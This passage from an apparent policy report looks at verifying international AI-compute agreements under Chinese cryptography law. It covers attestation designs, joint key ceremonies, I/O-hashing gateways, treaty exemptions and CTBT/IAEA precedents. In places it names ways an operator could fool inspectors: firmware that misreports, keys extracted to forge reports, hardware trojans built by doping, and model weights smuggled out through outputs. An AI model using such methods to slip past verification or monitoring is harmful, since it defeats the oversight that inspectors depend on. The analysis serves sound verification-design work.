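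A foreign inspector who checks attestation reports directly could make the same measurement, so a Chinese operator might regard even a simple firmware inspection as location tracking. This should matter little in a declared data centre, because the inspector already knows the address. If the operator still objected, its gateway could hold each report for a random time before sending it. The inspector could still check the signature but would learn almost nothing about location from the delay.

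Chinese authorities then moved from questioning one chip to limiting purchases of foreign chips more generally. In August 2025, according to press reports, officials discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market. In November, the authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres that were less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel their orders, and planned to decide case by case on projects that were further along.

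The policy was less consistent for private companies. After President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, Chinese customs officers reportedly refused at first to let it in. In late January 2026 the authorities reportedly approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. The authorities can change such instructions within weeks and without publishing them, so the rules in early 2026 are not a reliable guide to what a data centre may install later.

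These measures rest on different powers:

| Measure | Legal basis | Part of cryptography law? |
|---|---|---|
| Import licence for fast cryptographic cards and VPN hardware | Cryptography Law, Article 28 | Yes |
| Export licence for security chips and key management products | Cryptography Law and Export Control Law | Partly |
| Limits on exporting chip design know-how | Regulations on technology imports and exports | No, although they cover cryptography |
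| Security review of CII purchases | Cryptography Law, Article 27, and Cybersecurity Law | Partly |
| Questioning of NVIDIA over the H20 | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | No |
| Reported limits on foreign chips in 2025 and 2026 | Unpublished instructions | Apparently not |

The measures in the last two rows are the hardest for an inspection agreement to deal with. A manufacturer can respond to a rule on algorithms by adding SM2, and an operator can apply for a missing licence, but neither can do much about an unpublished instruction to stop buying a foreign chip. Under the reported rule for state-funded centres, the newest centres would have no foreign accelerators, so foreign attestation keys would be irrelevant there. Inspectors would have to check Chinese accelerators, whose keys normally come from Chinese manufacturers.

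## Two sets of keys, or an exemption by treaty

An accelerator that signs only with foreign algorithms may be unlawful in critical information infrastructure (CII). If it signs only with keys under Chinese control, the inspector has to trust the party being inspected. The two sides could build hardware that satisfies both the law and the inspector, or China could exempt inspections from its cryptography rules. Engineers have written far more about the hardware than lawyers have about the exemption. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions.

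### One report with two signatures

In the simplest design, the accelerator signs the same report twice. It holds two attestation keys (AKs), one for ECDSA with a certificate from the foreign manufacturer, and one for SM2 with a certificate that the Chinese authorities accept. It also needs two registers, because a report of SHA-384 measurements would still depend on a foreign hash. TPM 2.0 chips can already keep a separate set of registers for each hash algorithm and record every component in both. The accelerator would assemble the message

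M = N ‖ R(SHA) ‖ R(SM3) ‖ P(ECDSA) ‖ P(SM2)

where N is the inspector's nonce, the two R values are the registers and the two P values are the public keys. It would then sign M with each private key.

Including the public keys prevents one compliant chip from supplying the SM2 signatures for many other chips whose ECDSA keys the operator has extracted. The agreement must also specify whether a report needs both signatures or only one. A secret weakness in one algorithm is not enough to forge a report that needs both, but an attacker who needs only one signature can choose the weaker algorithm.

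The additional signature adds no evidence about the firmware, however. The same boot code takes both measurements and the same security processor makes both signatures, so a chip that misreports its firmware can do so in both. Anyone who opens the chip to extract one key can probably extract the other. Double signing does help against a weak algorithm or a dishonest certificate issuer.

A separate SM2 key could also protect inspections from sanctions. If a Chinese company or a neutral body certified that key, the certificate would remain valid after a revocation by NVIDIA, and the inspector could keep using it if the agreement allowed.

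Under the strict reading of the approval rule, double signing does not work in CII, because adding an SM2 signature does not make the ECDSA signature lawful. The ECDSA signature and its keys would still need review and appraisal by the State Cryptography Administration (SCA). Under the narrow reading, their legality is still doubtful. Double signing is more useful outside CII at level three of the multi-level protection scheme (MLPS), where the operator could present the SM2 signature to the assessor as the compliant mechanism. It is unclear whether a laboratory would certify a chip that also offers ECDSA.

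Only the manufacturer can add the second key, and some chips would need new silicon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developing more secure chips would take two years or more, including the time both sides need to become confident that nobody has planted a backdoor. Replacing a large share of existing chips would take over a year.

### A Chinese module that countersigns

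A Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) on the server's motherboard could countersign the foreign chip's report without any change to the accelerator:

1. The accelerator signs its report with ECDSA, as it does now.
2. The server passes the signed report A to the TCM.
3. The TCM computes the SM3 digest of A and signs it with its own AK, giving the countersignature C.
4. The inspector receives both A and C.

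C proves only that this module received these bytes, not that they are true, because the module cannot examine the accelerator. In its attestation standard, the State Cryptographic Administration distinguishes using the AK to sign the module's own state from using it for general signing, and countersigning another chip's report is general signing.

Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Let G mean that the accelerator is running the approved firmware. Then

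odds(G | A, C) = odds(G | A) × P(C | A, G) / P(C | A, not G)

The module signs whatever report it receives, so both probabilities on the right are 1 and the odds do not change. If the inspector saw a 10 percent chance that the operator had forged A with a stolen key, the chance is still 10 percent after a valid countersignature.

The countersignature also reveals any change made to the report after it left the server, and it gives an assessor a certified product that protects the data on its way out. The server could add A's digest to one of the module's registers and have the module report the registers' contents, which would show the inspector which software the server was running when it handed over the report. This would make it harder to substitute a report from another building, though a device posing as the accelerator could still relay one.

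A program on the server could instead check the ECDSA signature, with the TCM attesting to the program and its verdict, so that the inspector would handle only SM2 signatures. But the facility itself would be relying on ECDSA, which is arguably a clearer "use" of a foreign technique than before. The verdict could also be no more reliable than the report it is based on. Under the strict reading, the accelerator's signature needs the SCA's approval in either version.

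### Chinese hardware with jointly created keys

China could also supply certified hardware, either a Chinese accelerator or a separate inspection module, and let the other side examine it. This design needs no foreign algorithm or vendor-held foreign key, so it is lawful under both readings if the SCA accepts how the keys are made. It would also work in centres that have no foreign accelerators.

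The inspector's main worry would be that the Chinese manufacturer had kept a copy of the private key. The two sides can reduce this risk by creating the key together, so that neither knows all of it. With SM2, a joint ceremony could go as follows:

1. China picks a secret number d1 and the foreign side picks d2.
2. Each side publishes a hash of its public share, P1 = d1·G or P2 = d2·G, and then the share itself. The hashes stop either side from choosing its share after seeing the other's.
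3. Each side enters its secret number into the module through a separate input.
4. The module computes d = d1 + d2 modulo n and outputs the public key P = dG.
5. Both sides check that P = P1 + P2, and both sign a certificate for P.

On the small curve from the SM2 example, d1 = 4 gives P1 = (3, 1) and d2 = 3 gives P2 = (10, 6). The two points add up to (0, 6), which is 7G, so the module must have used d = 7. On a full-size curve, both sides could check this without learning each other's number.

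The ceremony proves that nobody had a copy of the key beforehand, but not that the module will keep it secret afterwards. A tampered input could pass d2 to the Chinese side, and a predictable random number generator would still expose d.

The procedure also fits awkwardly with the Chinese standard, under which the manufacturer generates the endorsement key (EK), the TCM generates the AK internally, and only user keys may come from outside. A jointly created key would therefore have to be a user key, without the AK's protection against forged reports, or the SCA would have to approve a new mechanism. The SCA would need to appraise the mechanism anyway for use in CII. A joint ceremony would have a better chance of approval than ECDSA, because it is new and no Chinese standard seems to cover it.

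The foreign side would still have to examine the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, with detailed imaging of the chips. If a share q of the modules is compromised and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of picking at least one bad module is about

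1 − (1 − q)^n

In a centre with 20,000 modules, inspecting one in a thousand means examining 20. If 1 percent of the modules were bad, the inspectors would have only an 18 percent chance of picking at least one bad module. They would need to examine about 300 for a 95 percent chance, and imaging might destroy many of those.

Inspectors who pick a bad module may also fail to recognise it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and recommends several layers of checks and neutral verification authorities. Cankaya is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, noting that researchers have built hidden flaws into chips by changing only the doping of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.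 Cankaya also points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The firmware-signing key is another weak point, because a Chinese manufacturer could sign firmware that reports false measurements. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the designer's power to sign updates among the problems of untrusted hardware and consider key revocation necessary. They also suggest that both sides create the reference values together by emulating a compliant start-up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a quorum of states could control the rules a chip enforces. The module could likewise accept only firmware that both sides had signed, although either side could then block an urgent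 security fix.

Aarne and Petrie also propose that blocs that do not trust each other each make their own security processor to a shared specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. They say this might raise overhead by, for example, 5 to 10 percent. Both processors could use SM2, but each SM2 signature contains a fresh random number, so two uncompromised processors would sign the same report differently. The device would therefore have to compare the reports before each processor signs. The foreign processor would also need a Chinese certificate to be used in CII.

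A joint module might also need American approval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a certification process similar to the American FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-3 approves modules for American standard algorithms, while the Chinese catalogue requires SM algorithms, so the module would need two modes or the parties would have to agree on their own certificate.

### Checks without a jointly trusted chip

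Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on processors that two rival states can both trust. Each side would use its own hardware, and the two would compare results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed on this principle. The gateway hashes all the data that enters or leaves a data centre and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter, a simple piece of glass, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator keeps the original data, and the inspector can later demand a random sample for checking in a secure facility.

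This gateway provides evidence of what the whole cluster did and needs no attestation key in the accelerator. It does not identify an accelerator's firmware, but evidence about the whole cluster may matter more for an agreement on AI. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The main weakness they report is that an operator could hide data in a model's outputs. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

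Hashing needs no secret key, so the gateway could use SM3 and avoid the question of foreign algorithms. But an inspector has more reason to worry about SM3 here than in firmware attestation, because the operator controls much of the traffic. Someone with a secret method for finding collisions could prepare two sets of data with the same hash and later present the harmless one. Hashing everything with both SM3 and SHA-256 would remove most of that risk, but under the strict reading SHA-256 would again need approval.

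The approvals for each design are roughly as follows. A purchase for CII that may affect national security also needs a security review.

| Design | CII, strict reading | CII, narrow reading | MLPS level three outside CII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures | Certified chip; SCA appraisal of the foreign signature and keys | Certified chip; foreign signature doubtful | Certified chip helps in the assessment |
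| TCM countersignature | Certified TCM; same appraisal | Certified TCM; foreign signature doubtful | Certified TCM helps in the assessment |
| Chinese hardware, joint keys | Certified hardware; appraisal of the key ceremony | Same as strict reading | Certified hardware helps in the assessment |
| Gateway with SM3 only | Probably a certified gateway | Probably a certified gateway | Certified gateway helps in the assessment |

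*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this kind of technology as feasible in principle but more mature in some areas than in others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lets a technical body choose the verification methods and requires the chips to be powered off if that body finds the methods insufficient. Under such a treaty, China would have a strong reason to change its own rules if no approved design satisfied the inspectors.

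### How a treaty takes effect in Chinese law

The Chinese constitution authorizes the State Council to conclude treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to decide whether to ratify the important ones. It does not establish whether a treaty ranks above a statute. Under a 1990 law on concluding treaties, any treaty with provisions that conflict with Chinese laws requires the Standing Committee's ratification. Less important agreements may need approval only from the State Council, or only from the ministry that signs them.

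Some Chinese statutes specify whether the statute or a treaty prevails when they conflict. Under the Civil Procedure Law, for example, the treaty prevails except where China has made a reservation. The Cryptography Law has no such clause. It mentions international obligations only in Article 28, as a reason to control exports of commercial cryptography. A treaty obligation can therefore justify further restrictions under this law, but the text provides no treaty-based exemption for operators.

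There is still a good argument that a ratified treaty would override the Cryptography Law. The Standing Committee adopted the Cryptography Law, so its later decision to ratify a treaty on AI inspections would plausibly have equal rank. China's Legislation Law prefers newer and more specific provisions when rules from the same body conflict, but that law was written for domestic legislation and applies to treaties only by analogy. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 also says that carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests, which a reluctant agency could cite against an override. An agreement that only the State Council had approved would have a weaker claim to override a statute.

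Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to which China is a party, China could not cite its own legislation to the other parties as an excuse for breaching the treaty. That would be little help to a data centre operator whom the SCA had fined for using ECDSA. The operator needs an exemption in a form that Chinese regulators apply.

### Who could grant the exemption

Much of the problem lies below the level of the statute. The State Council can change its own rule on approved algorithms in CII without the Standing Committee. The main obstacles have different owners:

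| Obstacle | Where the rule is | Who could remove it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM algorithms in certified products | Note to the certification catalogue | SCA and market regulator | Revised note or a new entry |
| Approval of algorithms and key management in CII | State Council regulations and SCA's 2025 rules | SCA for one technique; State Council for all inspections | Limited appraisal; amended regulations |
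| Certified products in CII | State Council regulations and SCA's 2025 rules | State Council | Amended regulations |
| Cryptographic assessment of CII | Cryptography Law, Article 27 | Standing Committee | Amendment or ratified treaty |
| Security review of CII purchases | Cryptography Law, Article 27 | Reviewing agencies for one purchase; Standing Committee for all | Favourable review; amendment or ratified treaty |
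| Core or ordinary cryptography for state secrets | Cryptography Law, Article 14 | Standing Committee | Amendment or ratified treaty |

The SCA cannot grant a general exemption on its own. Article 42 of the Cryptography Law requires it to make its rules in accordance with laws and administrative regulations, so a rule that waived the State Council's requirement would exceed its powers. Military data centres would need a separate decision from the Central Military Commission.

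A State Council decision is probably the most practical instrument. There is a precedent for exempting a class of foreign users, since the 1999 regulations exempted foreign embassies and consulates. The Legislation Law also lets the State Council suspend parts of its regulations for a particular matter, for a fixed time and within a fixed scope, which it could do for a trial in a few data centres. The SCA and the other two agencies would have to adjust the 2025 rules to match, because those lower-ranking rules would otherwise still impose the same requirement on operators.

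If the parties want the exemption to last, they should put it in a treaty that the Standing Committee ratifies, with a clause that names the equipment, algorithms and keys. A general promise to "facilitate verification" would let the SCA treat certification as part of that facilitation. The treaty should also cover replacement algorithms, because an exemption for ECDSA alone would not cover the post-quantum signatures that replace it.

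### Precedents from chemical and nuclear inspections

China has accepted foreign cryptography by treaty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, gives inspection teams the right to use codes when they communicate with their headquarters. This is the clearest precedent for the encrypted session between a Chinese facility and a foreign inspectorate, but it covers the inspectors' own messages and does not mention signing keys inside the inspected party's equipment.

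The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban comes closer to attestation, because its stations sign their data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 report from the American laboratory Sandia, recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members and said all critical stations should use them. With a shared secret key, any state that could check the data could also forge it. A year later, Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a public-key system for creating and distributing the keys.

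*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how such a system worked in practice. The paper does not name the organisation, but the details fit the test-ban network: a project that began in 1999, distrustful member states, and sensors for airborne particles and for vibrations in the earth and oceans. Some members worried about spreading encryption technology, so the organisation chose the American signature algorithm DSA, whose keys can sign but not encrypt, over RSA. Negotiators on AI could make the same choice for reports that need no secrecy, although the reports would still fall under the Chinese rules.

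A team on site generated each key pair, checked the process and sent the public key to a management centre in a message that the observers had signed. The private keys stayed at the stations. The centre issued a certificate only if at least m of n authorised operators approved. The organisation had considered splitting the certificate issuer's key among several parties, but no practical method existed for DSA at the time, so it divided the authority to issue certificates among the operators instead. To replace a key, the station would sign its request for a new certificate with the old key.

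The host's own staff may already do part of this work. In April 2026 the test-ban organisation (CTBTO) ran a course in Vienna, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, where station operators learned to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. According to its agenda, the course covered instruments from Guralp (British), Nanometrics (Canadian) and Kinemetrics (American).

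China hosts several of the stations, including radionuclide station RN20 in Beijing, which is pictured in NTI's tutorial *Nuclear Testing*. Their legal basis under Chinese cryptography law is less clear. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, so the stations cannot rely on the treaty to override Chinese statutes. China's first stations formally joined the network around the end of 2016, when the ban on foreign cryptography products was still in force. The authorities must have approved the arrangement, used Chinese equipment, or decided that the rules did not apply. Any of these would be encouraging for an AI agreement, because each suggests that China can settle the matter administratively, but lawyers could cite only a published approval as precedent.

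An AI data centre differs from a monitoring station in ways that weaken the comparison:

- **Outside evidence.** If one station sends false data about an explosion, sensors in neighbouring countries can contradict it. No outside sensor can easily contradict an accelerator's report about its firmware.
- **Scale.** The test-ban network has a few hundred stations worldwide. A single data centre may have 20,000 accelerators, which is too many for observers to watch each key being made.
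- **Other uses.** A station only collects data for the treaty, whereas an accelerator holds model weights and customers' data.
- **Openness.** All members may see the test-ban data, but a Chinese operator would want its attestation reports kept confidential.

Crawford and Chadwick also found that the procedures took a lot of staff time and that many users found public-key cryptography difficult to understand. When they wrote, only a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data.

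Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for equipment that belongs to the inspectors. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at facilities around the world. Its newer cameras protect their data with three layers of cryptography. The camera module signs and encrypts each picture before sending it out, and opening the housing destroys the keys. Some older monitoring devices shared a secret key with the inspectorate, while later ones generate their own key pair and release only the public key.

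A 1988 agreement lets the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear facilities in China. Permission for any cryptographic equipment there probably comes from this agreement and its confidential technical arrangements, though it is not clear which algorithms the devices in China use or whether the SCA had to approve them. The arrangement is a much better legal model for an inspector's own gateway or sealed module than for NVIDIA's keys. An IAEA camera monitors the operator's equipment from outside, and the operator can work without it. An attestation key is part of the accelerator that does the work, and the company that controls the accelerator's firmware is neither a party to the agreement nor an international inspectorate.

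The 1988 agreement is also voluntary. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China draws up the list of facilities from which the IAEA may choose, and it can remove facilities from that list. China could accept foreign cryptography under the agreement because it decided where the equipment might go. An AI agreement would have to cover the largest data centres whether or not China offered them, including some that the authorities have designated as CII.
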